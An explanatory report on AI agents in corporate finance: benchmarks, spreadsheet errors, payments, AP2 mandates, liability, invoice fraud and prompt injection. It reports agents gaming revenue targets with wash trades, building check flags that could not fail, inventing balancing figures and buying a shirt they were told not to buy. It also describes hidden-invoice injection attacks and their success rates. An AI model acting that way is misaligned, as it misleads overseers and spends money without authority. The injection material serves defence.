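Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put 11 models in charge of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The lender starts with $15 million, and if its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Each month the agent can check the bank balance, read past records, study the market and request a cash projection based on its own assumptions. It then chooses one action: close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive and may be only 70% of the amount requested, so an agent that waits until cash is nearly gone may fail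 even if it wins funding.

Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the models' runs lasted the full 132 months. Two experienced finance professionals also played the simulation, and both survived.

| | Runs that survived | Months spent closing the books | Months spent seeking money | Average amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 94.3% | 3.4% | $207.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 28.1% | 13.5% | $92.4 million |
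| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 10.0% | 7.2% | $61.9 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 0.0% | 5.2% | $25.9 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | $1.7 million |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The professionals had built up cash in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month and then did almost nothing until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B requested many forecasts, but all of them were based on an optimistic plan that it had never compared with the company's records.

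The simulation is harsher than real life in one respect, because a real finance team can close the books and talk to lenders in the same month. Each model had only about five runs, so the small Qwen model's lead over a much larger Qwen model may be partly due to luck. All 11 models are now out of date.

CEO-Bench tested newer models on a broader job. The agent starts a subscription software company with $1 million and runs it for 500 days, deciding on prices, advertising, product development and capacity. It can query 19 database tables, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they are willing to pay. Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

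| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $0.08 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $0.03 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.76 million |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. A model's best run also overstates how well it usually does. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made over $10 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

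A simple program did better than every agent. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues had searched many versions of these rules for the best one, an advantage the agents didn't have. Even so, an agent that constantly revises its decisions won't necessarily beat a sensible set of fixed rules.

The stronger agents showed some good forecasting habits. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast cash for the following weeks at different customer renewal rates. For the next week, it calculated $12.61 million if 90% of customers renewed, $12.53 million if 65% did, and $12.46 million if only 40% did and the company cut its spending. The late-customer example needs the same kind of range, with each figure tied to a stated assumption.

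Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own programming tools, than in the researchers' simple harness. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which could do considerably better.

An agent's target can also distort its decisions. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents had a revenue target, some pairs of rivals sold goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record more revenue. An agent with a month-end cash target might similarly delay supplier payments until the first of the next month.

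### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and kept notes on the shop's balances and projected cash flow. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave away goods when employees pressed it, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that nearly all the shop's customers qualified for its 25% employee discount. The agent then announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

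Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Besides running on newer models, the agent could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Some of the improvement came from employees, who had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

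Anthropic also added a second agent as "chief executive" to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

People still checked every purchase, because Anthropic hadn't given the agent a way to pay. They also had to stop it from agreeing to an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law. One small shop, with customers who enjoyed tricking the agent, isn't a good guide to failure rates in an ordinary finance department. But it shows that better information and fixed procedures can turn an agent's losses into profits even when the agent still needs supervision.

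### Errors in AI-built financial models

A financial model is a spreadsheet that calculates a forecast from assumptions. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 agents to build financial models from scratch for 101 tasks. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a spreadsheet had to get every answer right and meet nearly all of more than 100 criteria, many of them about layout and ease of review. Judged on answers alone, the top agent got 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty fully right, and 45% of the hardest.

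| Cause of wrong answers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash and ignored an available credit line |
| Unfinished or broken file | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product exceed 100% |

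The first two causes account for 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures. As in the month-end close, the best agents often calculate the wrong thing, though they seldom make mistakes in the calculation itself.

One task required a daily model over ten years, which included some daily costs. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the annual total by twelve gets $3,041.67 for both, which is close enough to look right. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. But it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period in the spreadsheet, so the model was hard to reuse, and the model broke when key inputs changed a lot.

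People make mistakes in spreadsheets too. *Kale* (2026) cites earlier studies that found errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. If such errors were independent, a sheet with 100 formulas would have about a 2% chance of being error-free.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with AI on building ten large financial models of the kind that investment bankers use. Experts scored 77.2% on average and took 18.3 hours, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% in about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8% in 43 minutes. The graders judged that one of the experts' ten models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's would take longer to repair than to rebuild from scratch. The experts' models generally worked, but some of their forecasts were too simple, such as those that kept a cost at a fixed percentage of sales despite a visible trend.

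Both agents often typed in a number where the spreadsheet needed a formula. *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of Poeltl and colleagues' test, includes a case in which Claude's Excel add-in did this for an entire model. The typed figures can all be right when they are entered, but they won't update, so a reviewer can find them by changing an input. In the late-customer example, moving the €60,000 receipt to week two should reduce week one's closing balance to −€10,000 and leave week two's at €30,000. If week one still shows €50,000, the cell contains a typed number instead of a formula.

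Krumdick and colleagues also found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had made up a figure. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard Excel function. ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) recommends looking for made-up balancing figures and for hidden rows, columns and sheets. It also recommends checking that debts don't become negative and that formulas stay the same from one period to the next, since AI tools often change them partway through a forecast.

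Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, told ICAEW that an AI tool missed links to other files until he pointed them out, so reviewers should check for such links themselves.

The checks an agent builds into its own spreadsheet need testing too. In Poeltl and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. That check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. In dozens of spreadsheets, the overall error flag could show "OK" while some checks were broken. Grok 4.6's flag, for example, counted only cells containing the word "FAIL" and ignored checks that had crashed. A reviewer can test a flag by putting an error into one of the later weeks and seeing whether the flag changes.

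ICAEW also suggests asking the AI the same question in slightly different words and comparing the answers. This reveals a mistake only if it doesn't appear in every answer.

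## Making payments

A bookkeeper can correct a wrong ledger entry next month, but a wrong payment puts money in somebody else's account, and the company may need that person's cooperation to get it back. How much an agent should do alone therefore depends on how the company pays as well as on how accurate the agent is.

### From approved invoice to settled payment

Suppose the company has approved the €14,400 software invoice, which is due on 31 January. The agent first chooses what to pay and when. It goes through the approved invoices, subtracts credit notes, leaves out disputed bills and compares the due dates with the cash forecast. Paying early is sometimes better than waiting until the due date. If a supplier takes 2% off a €10,000 invoice for payment within 10 days instead of 30, paying €9,800 twenty days early saves €200. That is an annual return of about 37% (200 ÷ 9,800 × 365 ÷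 20), far more than most companies pay to borrow.

Next the agent prepares the payment instruction, which contains the payee's name and account number, the amount, the currency, the date and a reference. The model has to pick the invoice, but ordinary software should copy the amount from the ledger and the account number from the supplier's record, since models sometimes misread IBANs.

Then someone releases the instruction to the bank. Before release, a mistake takes only time to fix, but afterwards the business can lose the whole payment. Whether the agent acts alone or waits for approval matters most at this step.

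Finally, the agent confirms the payment. The bank may accept an instruction and later reject the payment, or the supplier's bank may return it. The agent should mark the invoice as paid only when the bank reports that the payment has settled or the payment appears on the bank statement.

A missing reply from the bank is more dangerous than a rejection. If the connection fails just after the agent sends a payment instruction, the agent can't tell whether the bank received it, and sending it again may pay the supplier twice. Payment software commonly prevents this by giving each payment a unique identifier, so that the bank's system ignores a repeated request. The harness should assign the identifier, because if the model makes up a new one for the second attempt, the bank's system won't recognize the repeat.

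### Which payment mistakes get noticed

| Mistake | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | Agent pays a company with a similar name | The unpaid supplier, after the due date |
| Amount too low | Agent subtracts a credit note twice | The supplier |
| Amount too high | Agent overlooks a credit note | Perhaps nobody |
| Wrong date | Agent pays four weeks early, just before wages are due | The finance team, if cash runs short |
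| Duplicate | Agent pays an invoice and then the reminder for it | Perhaps nobody |
| Wrong purpose | Agent pays a subsidiary's bill from the parent company's account | Whoever reviews balances between the two companies |

Suppliers complain about missing money but have less reason to report overpayments. Bank reconciliation also won't reveal a duplicate payment if the agent recorded both payments, because the ledger and the bank statement then agree. A company can find many of these overpayments by asking its largest suppliers for a statement of account and looking for credits in its favour.

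None of the accounting tests described so far involved sending real money, so their scores for choosing accounts or closing the books don't measure how often agents make payment errors.

### How final each kind of payment is

Payment finality is the point after which the payer can't reverse a payment without the recipient's cooperation. It varies a lot between payment types.

| Payment type | When it becomes final | What a business can do about a mistake |
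|---|---|---|
| Card | Often only after several months, when the time for disputes runs out | Dispute fraud, duplicate charges, wrong amounts or missing goods through the card issuer |
| Bank debit, which the supplier collects | From days to months, depending on the scheme | Euro area: a refund for any reason within eight weeks under the standard scheme, but no refund of an authorised debit under the business-only scheme. US: about two banking days to return an unauthorised debit |
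| Wire | Once the recipient's bank accepts it | Ask the banks to seek the money's return, which may need the recipient's consent |
| Instant transfer | Within seconds | The same as for a wire, but with almost no time to cancel |
| Stablecoin | Once the blockchain confirms it, often within seconds or minutes | Ask the recipient. The issuer can sometimes freeze tokens, but seldom does so for an ordinary mistake |

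Companies also pay many suppliers by ordinary bank transfer, which they can usually cancel until their bank processes it. The rules of the ACH network, which carries batches of bank payments in the US, let the sender reverse a duplicate or a payment to the wrong recipient within five banking days. But a reversal may fail if the recipient has already moved the money.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and British banks run a similar check. This can prevent some payments to the wrong payee, but only if somebody acts on the warning. The harness should block the payment when the names don't match, because an agent trying to complete its task may dismiss the warning.

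A company has to review a payment before release if it can't be reversed, but if it can, a review the next morning may still save the money. Suppose an agent sends €10,000 a month to the wrong payees. The company loses €1,000 a month if it recovers 90% of that and €8,000 if it recovers 20%, although the agent is equally accurate in both cases. A company can therefore reasonably let an agent act alone with a low-limit card that works at one shop, while having a person approve every wire to a new payee.

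Cards have limits too. Disputing a charge can recover money for chairs that never arrived, but if the agent chose chairs it shouldn't have, the company depends on the shop's return policy. Many suppliers also refuse cards for large invoices because of the fees.

Many new payment systems for agents settle in stablecoins by default, mainly because transfers work around the clock and software can control them. Demand for these systems is uncertain. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes of a June discussion, reports that one of them, x402, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but volumes then fell substantially, and incentives may have inflated the early figures. For supplier bills that a company pays once a month, round-the-clock settlement is a small benefit compared with the loss of recourse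 if a payment goes wrong.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent pays with a company's card, the shop and the bank need evidence that somebody authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is designed to provide this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a payer authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signer uses a secret key, which lets others check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it.

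AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a system built around online checkouts. Its first version supports cards, while real-time bank transfers are still on the roadmap, so it suits a company's online purchases better than its monthly supplier payments. Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy ten chairs for up to €2,000 from either of two shops while the manager is away. The purchase works like this:

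1. The agent turns the request into limits on the items, quantity, shops and price. It puts them into two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They are open because nobody has chosen a particular basket yet.
2. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary software without a language model, shows the limits to the manager. The manager confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
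3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the exact contents and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this basket with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed basket, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the manager's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
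7. The shop signs a receipt for the purchase and the processor signs one for the payment.

The process is simpler if the manager is present, because the manager approves the finished basket and signs the closed mandates directly. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's current specification, requires ordinary code to do all the checking. Software that doesn't recognise one of the limits must refuse the mandate, and the shop can then ask the manager to approve the basket in person.

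No single company outside the agent's own system needs to hold the whole record:

| Participant | What it signs | What it can later show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The chosen purchase and payment | Both mandates and both receipts |
| Shop | The basket and the purchase receipt | What it offered, and which purchase limits the agent presented |
| Credential provider | – | The payee, amount and payment limits |
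| Payment processor | The payment receipt | The payee and amount, and whether the payment succeeded |

The wallet's record therefore contains only a hash that matches the shop's basket, not a list of the chairs. In a dispute, someone has to combine the wallet's record with the shop's. AP2 doesn't specify how long participants must keep their records or how others can retrieve them, so a company should keep its own copies.

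It also matters whose key signed the limits. In one version of the system, the key belongs to the payer. In another, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the payer consents on the provider's screen. The shop then has the provider's statement that the manager agreed, which is weaker evidence if the company's dispute is with that provider.

### Why proof of authorisation isn't proof of intent

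AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the manager wants. If the manager asks for meeting-room chairs but the agent lists desk chairs, and the manager confirms without noticing, the signatures prove that the manager approved desk chairs. The documentation for AP2's older version 0.1 includes this kind of mistake in a non-binding list of possible disputes. It names the basket signed by the user as the key evidence, which would probably count against the user.

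An agent can also stay within every limit and still buy something the company doesn't want, such as ten chairs that a colleague already ordered the day before. The mandate can restrict the product, shop and price, but its standard limits can't make the purchase depend on whether the company still needs the chairs. A signature also doesn't show that the company's rules allowed the office manager to spend €2,000.

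AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent hostile text from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signed limits are meant to keep the worst possible loss small whatever the agent does, but a small loss repeated every week can still add up to a large one.

Systems without such limits produce even less useful evidence. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026) describes an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access that its owner approved weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy and the payment service has a valid charge, but nothing links the three records. The article suggests giving each task a reference that every company involved records, and having the shop check the task's limits at checkout.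 AP2 does something similar with hashes and mandates, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss.

### The card networks' schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its messages to a shop, so the shop can tell an approved agent from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number that the network can recognise and restrict. Neither feature alone shows whether the company wanted the particular purchase.

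Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that it creates a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user authorised. It is compatible with AP2, which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the association, says a group chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard will base its payment specifications on both Verifiable Intent and AP2.

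The information also has to reach the companies that handle a disputed charge. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for these companies to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. The work is aimed at consumers, so a future standard may not cover a business's own approval rules.

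### How spending caps add up

A spending cap limits the loss without requiring anyone to predict which mistake the agent will make. If all the agents have the same daily cap and none of the money comes back:

maximum loss = number of agents × daily cap × days until someone checks

| Arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| One agent with a €5,000 daily cap, checked daily | €5,000 |
| Ten such agents, checked daily | €50,000 |
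| Ten such agents, with three days' spending before a check | €150,000 |
| One agent with a daily cap of €5,000 per payee and 20 payees, checked daily | €100,000 |
| Ten agents sharing an account with €20,000 and no overdraft | €20,000 |

If a €5,000 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after, so a review at nine in the morning may find €10,000 missing. A cap on spending over any 24-hour period prevents this.

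Small caps on individual payees can add up to a large total. Dakota, a payments company, warns in its documentation that every new payee brings a separate budget unless there is also an overall ceiling. It therefore requires a ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due. Otherwise, an agent could schedule far more than its limit before spending anything.

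AP2's *Payment Mandate* similarly distinguishes a limit on each payment from a total budget. A company could allow monthly payments of up to €1,200 to one supplier, with a maximum of twelve payments and €12,000 in total. To enforce the total, software has to keep a record of every earlier payment under that mandate. Each mandate has its own budget, so ten mandates can multiply the amount that can be spent, just as ten agents can.

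AP2 also has to prevent an agent from using a mandate for two purchases at the same time. The agent's software must wait for a rejection before it presents the mandate again. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* also allows wallets, networks and processors to refuse overlapping uses, but doesn't require them to. The protection therefore depends partly on ordinary code in the agent's system working properly.

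Unclear units can also make a payment limit unreliable. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example for that limit contains decimals. Its example for a total budget is 1000.00, with no unit. A program that reads a limit of 20000 as cents allows €200, while one that reads it as euros allows €20,000. A company should test each limit by trying a payment just above it.

Caps also block correct payments. An agent with a €5,000 limit can't pay the €14,400 software invoice, and it might try to pay it in three parts. The harness should add up all payments for the same invoice and send the whole invoice to a person if the total exceeds the cap. Raising every agent's cap to fit the largest bill would be easier but would expose the company to much larger losses, even on days when no large bill is due.

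### Who bears the loss

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports the law firm Gamma Law's view that US courts can't impose damages on software. Responsibility must therefore fall on a user, developer, operator or other legal party. By default, a business that gave an agent access to its bank account usually bears the loss.

In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and most other transfers that a business sends from its bank account. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from any unauthorised payment that passes it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got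 access through a source it controlled. A company that gave an AI agent access to its bank account will find that hard to prove.

However, the bank must also follow any written restriction on payments that it has agreed with the customer, which is a strong reason to set a payment limit at the bank. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the bank doesn't know about it and has little reason to refund a payment above it.

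In the EU and the UK, banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but a payment that the company's agent was allowed to make is likely to count as authorised even if it was a mistake. If the instruction contains the wrong account number, a bank that follows it usually isn't liable for paying the wrong person. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to help recover the money, and it may be liable if it failed to carry out a required check of the payee's name.

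Consumers have protections that many businesses lack:

- **US:** Regulation E can limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a lost card or code quickly. It doesn't cover business accounts.
- **EU and UK:** The law generally caps a payer's loss from a stolen card or login at €50 or £35, unless the payer was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. It also requires the bank to prove that the payer authorised a disputed payment. Banks and larger businesses can agree to drop both rules. The UK protects businesses with fewer than ten staff and low turnover much like consumers.
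- **US credit cards:** The $50 limit on losses from unauthorised use also covers business cards. But a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms, and the limit doesn't apply to someone the company allowed to use the card.

These differences matter more when a thief steals a login than when an agent makes a mistake, because even consumers may have trouble recovering money if they gave the agent access themselves. Regulation E, for example, generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the access details to whoever made it.

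A company can still ask the unintended recipient to return the money and sue if the recipient refuses. It may also have a claim against the agent's vendor, but software contracts commonly limit damages to the fees paid over a certain period. If a company pays €500 a month and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, it can recover no more than €6,000 of a €50,000 loss from the vendor. Clifford Chance expects contracts to largely determine who bears the loss in business payments, and notes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

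Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), advice from another law firm, recommends defining the agent's authority precisely, including amounts, permitted sellers, timing and how much discretion it has. It also recommends recording what the payer reviewed and approved. A company that tells its agent only to "pay what's due" will struggle to show later that a payment went beyond those instructions.

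The UK Treasury has indicated that new payment rules will address agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority is also expected to issue guidance, according to Clifford Chance's notes. Participants in the June discussion were still expecting the first lawsuits. They thought some would involve agents that ran up large costs while legitimately pursuing their assigned goal, a situation that the rules on unauthorised payments don't address well.

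No one can calculate a loss rate for agents from public cases, because private companies seldom have to disclose that they paid the wrong supplier. People using ordinary software made one of the best-documented mistaken business payments. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and a court first ruled that they could, but Citibank won on appeal in September 2022.

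## Fraudulent invoices and hostile instructions

Accounts-payable staff, who check and pay suppliers' bills, have to deal with fraud as well as mistakes. An agent that takes over their work faces the same frauds and a newer kind of attack, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent in a document it will read.

### Frauds that staff already face

The simplest fraud is a bill for something the company never ordered, such as printer toner. The sender may post the same bill to thousands of companies and hope that a few pay without checking. In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as a senior manager and asks for an urgent payment. The Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes a real case in which someone got a convincing email of this kind that seemed to come from their boss, while the boss was sitting next to them.

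A fraudulent change of bank details is harder to detect because almost everything else can be genuine. Suppose a criminal has broken into the software supplier's email account. The real €14,400 invoice arrives, followed by a message that the supplier has changed banks. The company did order the subscription, and the amount and tax are right. If the company pays the new account, its ledger and bank statement will agree, and it will probably discover the fraud only when the supplier asks for payment.

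Criminals often commit these frauds by taking over or imitating a business email account, a method known as business email compromise. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses rose 10% from $2.77 billion in 2024, and only investment fraud cost victims more. CyberScoop notes that most of the losses were through wire transfers, which are hard to reverse.

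British losses are smaller and falling. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, puts the 2025 losses from invoice and mandate scams at £41.3 million. In these scams, a criminal redirects a genuine payment (the "mandate" is unrelated to AP2's signed mandates). Business accounts lost £28.0 million of the total, down from £43.6 million in 2020. CEO fraud cost £5.6 million, less than half the 2024 figure. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education. The two countries' totals aren't directly comparable, because the American one comes from victims' complaints and the British one from banks.

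Payments fraud is often attempted even where it rarely causes losses. The Association for Financial Professionals (2026) reports in *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* that 76% of US organisations faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, while 17% used AI to fight it. Criminals also use AI, and SOCRadar, a security vendor, cites an FBI table that links more than $30 million of losses from business email compromise to it. That is about 1% of all losses from such fraud, but victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email, so the true share is probably higher.

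### How a document can give an agent instructions

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of an invoice as one sequence. Developers train the model to follow the instructions and the request and to treat the invoice as information, but nothing inside the model strictly separates them. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in this sequence that the model follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into a chat, and indirect if it arrives in an outside document, email or web page. Finance agents mainly face indirect injection, because much of their work is reading documents from outsiders.

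*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, gives the example of a legitimate-looking invoice with hidden text that makes an AI assistant report the attacker's bank account instead of the supplier's. The company uses the assistant's output to schedule payments, and staff can't compare every account number with the original. An attacker might also try to make an agent skip a check or reveal confidential data. AP2's signed mandates don't remove the danger, because a misled agent can still produce a valid payment, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out.

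An ordinary false invoice can deceive an agent without any prompt injection. If the bill openly lists a criminal's account number and the agent pays it, the agent has accepted false information rather than followed a hostile instruction. A model that resists every injection could still pay an invoice for toner that never existed, so its score for resisting injection is weak evidence of how well it detects fraud.

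### How often injection succeeds

Recent models resist most test attacks, but the results depend heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October 2026. The results for Claude models come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and the earlier *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

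| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct injection | – | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | – | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
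| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the right measure of an attacker's chances, though it is a poor measure of a bookkeeper's reliability. If a company received 20 hostile documents a year and each had an independent 2.87% chance of working, there would be a 44% chance that at least one did. Most real attacks are probably weaker than those in the tests, but an agent that notices an injection should still stop and alert someone, because the sender can keep trying if the agent quietly ignores the text and carries on.

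The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that an attack success rate measured in one setting can be useless in another. An accounting agent that reads invoices through a fixed connection may be much safer than one that clicks through suppliers' websites. But browser agents have improved. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

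The table can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because AI developers use different tests and report them differently, according to VentureBeat. Even one developer's results can conflict. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that the system card, Anthropic's report on its own tests, understated this. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September 2026 Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

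Security firms can still attack AI agents successfully. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Reco planted a fake internal note in a customer record and asked an agent running on Claude Fable 5 to draft a follow-up message. The agent had been told never to obey text inside records, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. Both firms sell security products, and one success doesn't show how often such an attack works, but Reco's test resembles a finance agent's routine work.

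None of these figures measures how often a current accounts-payable agent would send money to an attacker. A company would have to test that with its own harness and controls.

### Controls and what each leaves open

OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. A company should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes follow hostile instructions, and limit the damage this can do.

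**A supplier register that the agent can't edit** lists each approved supplier and its bank account. If ordinary code copies the account number from the register into every payment, a different number on an invoice has no effect, whether it is printed visibly or hidden in text for the agent to read. This is probably the most valuable control. But the agent can still choose the wrong supplier, pay a real one too much or pay a dishonest one that somebody approved. The register also has to be updated when suppliers change banks, so fraudsters will target whoever can edit it.

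**Confirmation through a separate channel.** Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee should phone the supplier on a number the company already had. A number in the email requesting the change may belong to a criminal, and a reply may go to an account the criminal has hijacked. Relying on an incoming call isn't safe either, because software can imitate a voice. The harness can keep the bank details locked until an employee records the call, but it can't verify that the call took place. New suppliers are harder to verify because the company may have no trusted number for them.

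Payee-name checks can reveal that an account belongs to someone other than the supplier. They don't help if a criminal invents a supplier and opens an account in its name, because the names will match. The recipient's bank may have other information that makes the account suspicious. In March 2025, the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The recipient's bank recognised the account and queried the payment, which allowed the city's bank to recall it.

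Requiring each invoice to match a purchase order stops most bills for things nobody ordered. It doesn't catch changed bank details, because the order behind the invoice is genuine. Rent, subscriptions and legal fees often have no purchase order, so the check can't cover them.

One defence is to use separate components for reading invoices and preparing payments. The first component reads the invoice and has no access to payments. It returns only a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's number in the register, the invoice number, the date and the amount. Ordinary code checks these fields, and the second component prepares the payment without access to the invoice. Hostile text in the invoice then has no direct route to the payment tool. However, the first component can still return the wrong amount, such as €41,400 instead of €14,400. If it can also pass on a free-text note, the note may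 contain the hostile instruction. Without such notes, the second component may lack useful information, such as a supplier's warning that it has billed the wrong company.

Making the reading agent read-only isn't enough if staff then pay whatever account number it reports, as in the *A2AS* example. *A2AS* therefore also proposes that a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

**Warnings and filters.** The harness can mark outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to follow it. This is easy to do, but Reco's test shows that a model may ignore the warning. A filter can instead remove suspicious text before the model sees it, but it may also remove something useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed about 73% of tasks in one benchmark without a filter and 64% with one, even when there was no attack. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer filters may do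 less harm, but a company should measure a filter's effect on normal invoices as well as on attacks.

### Whether agents or staff are easier to deceive

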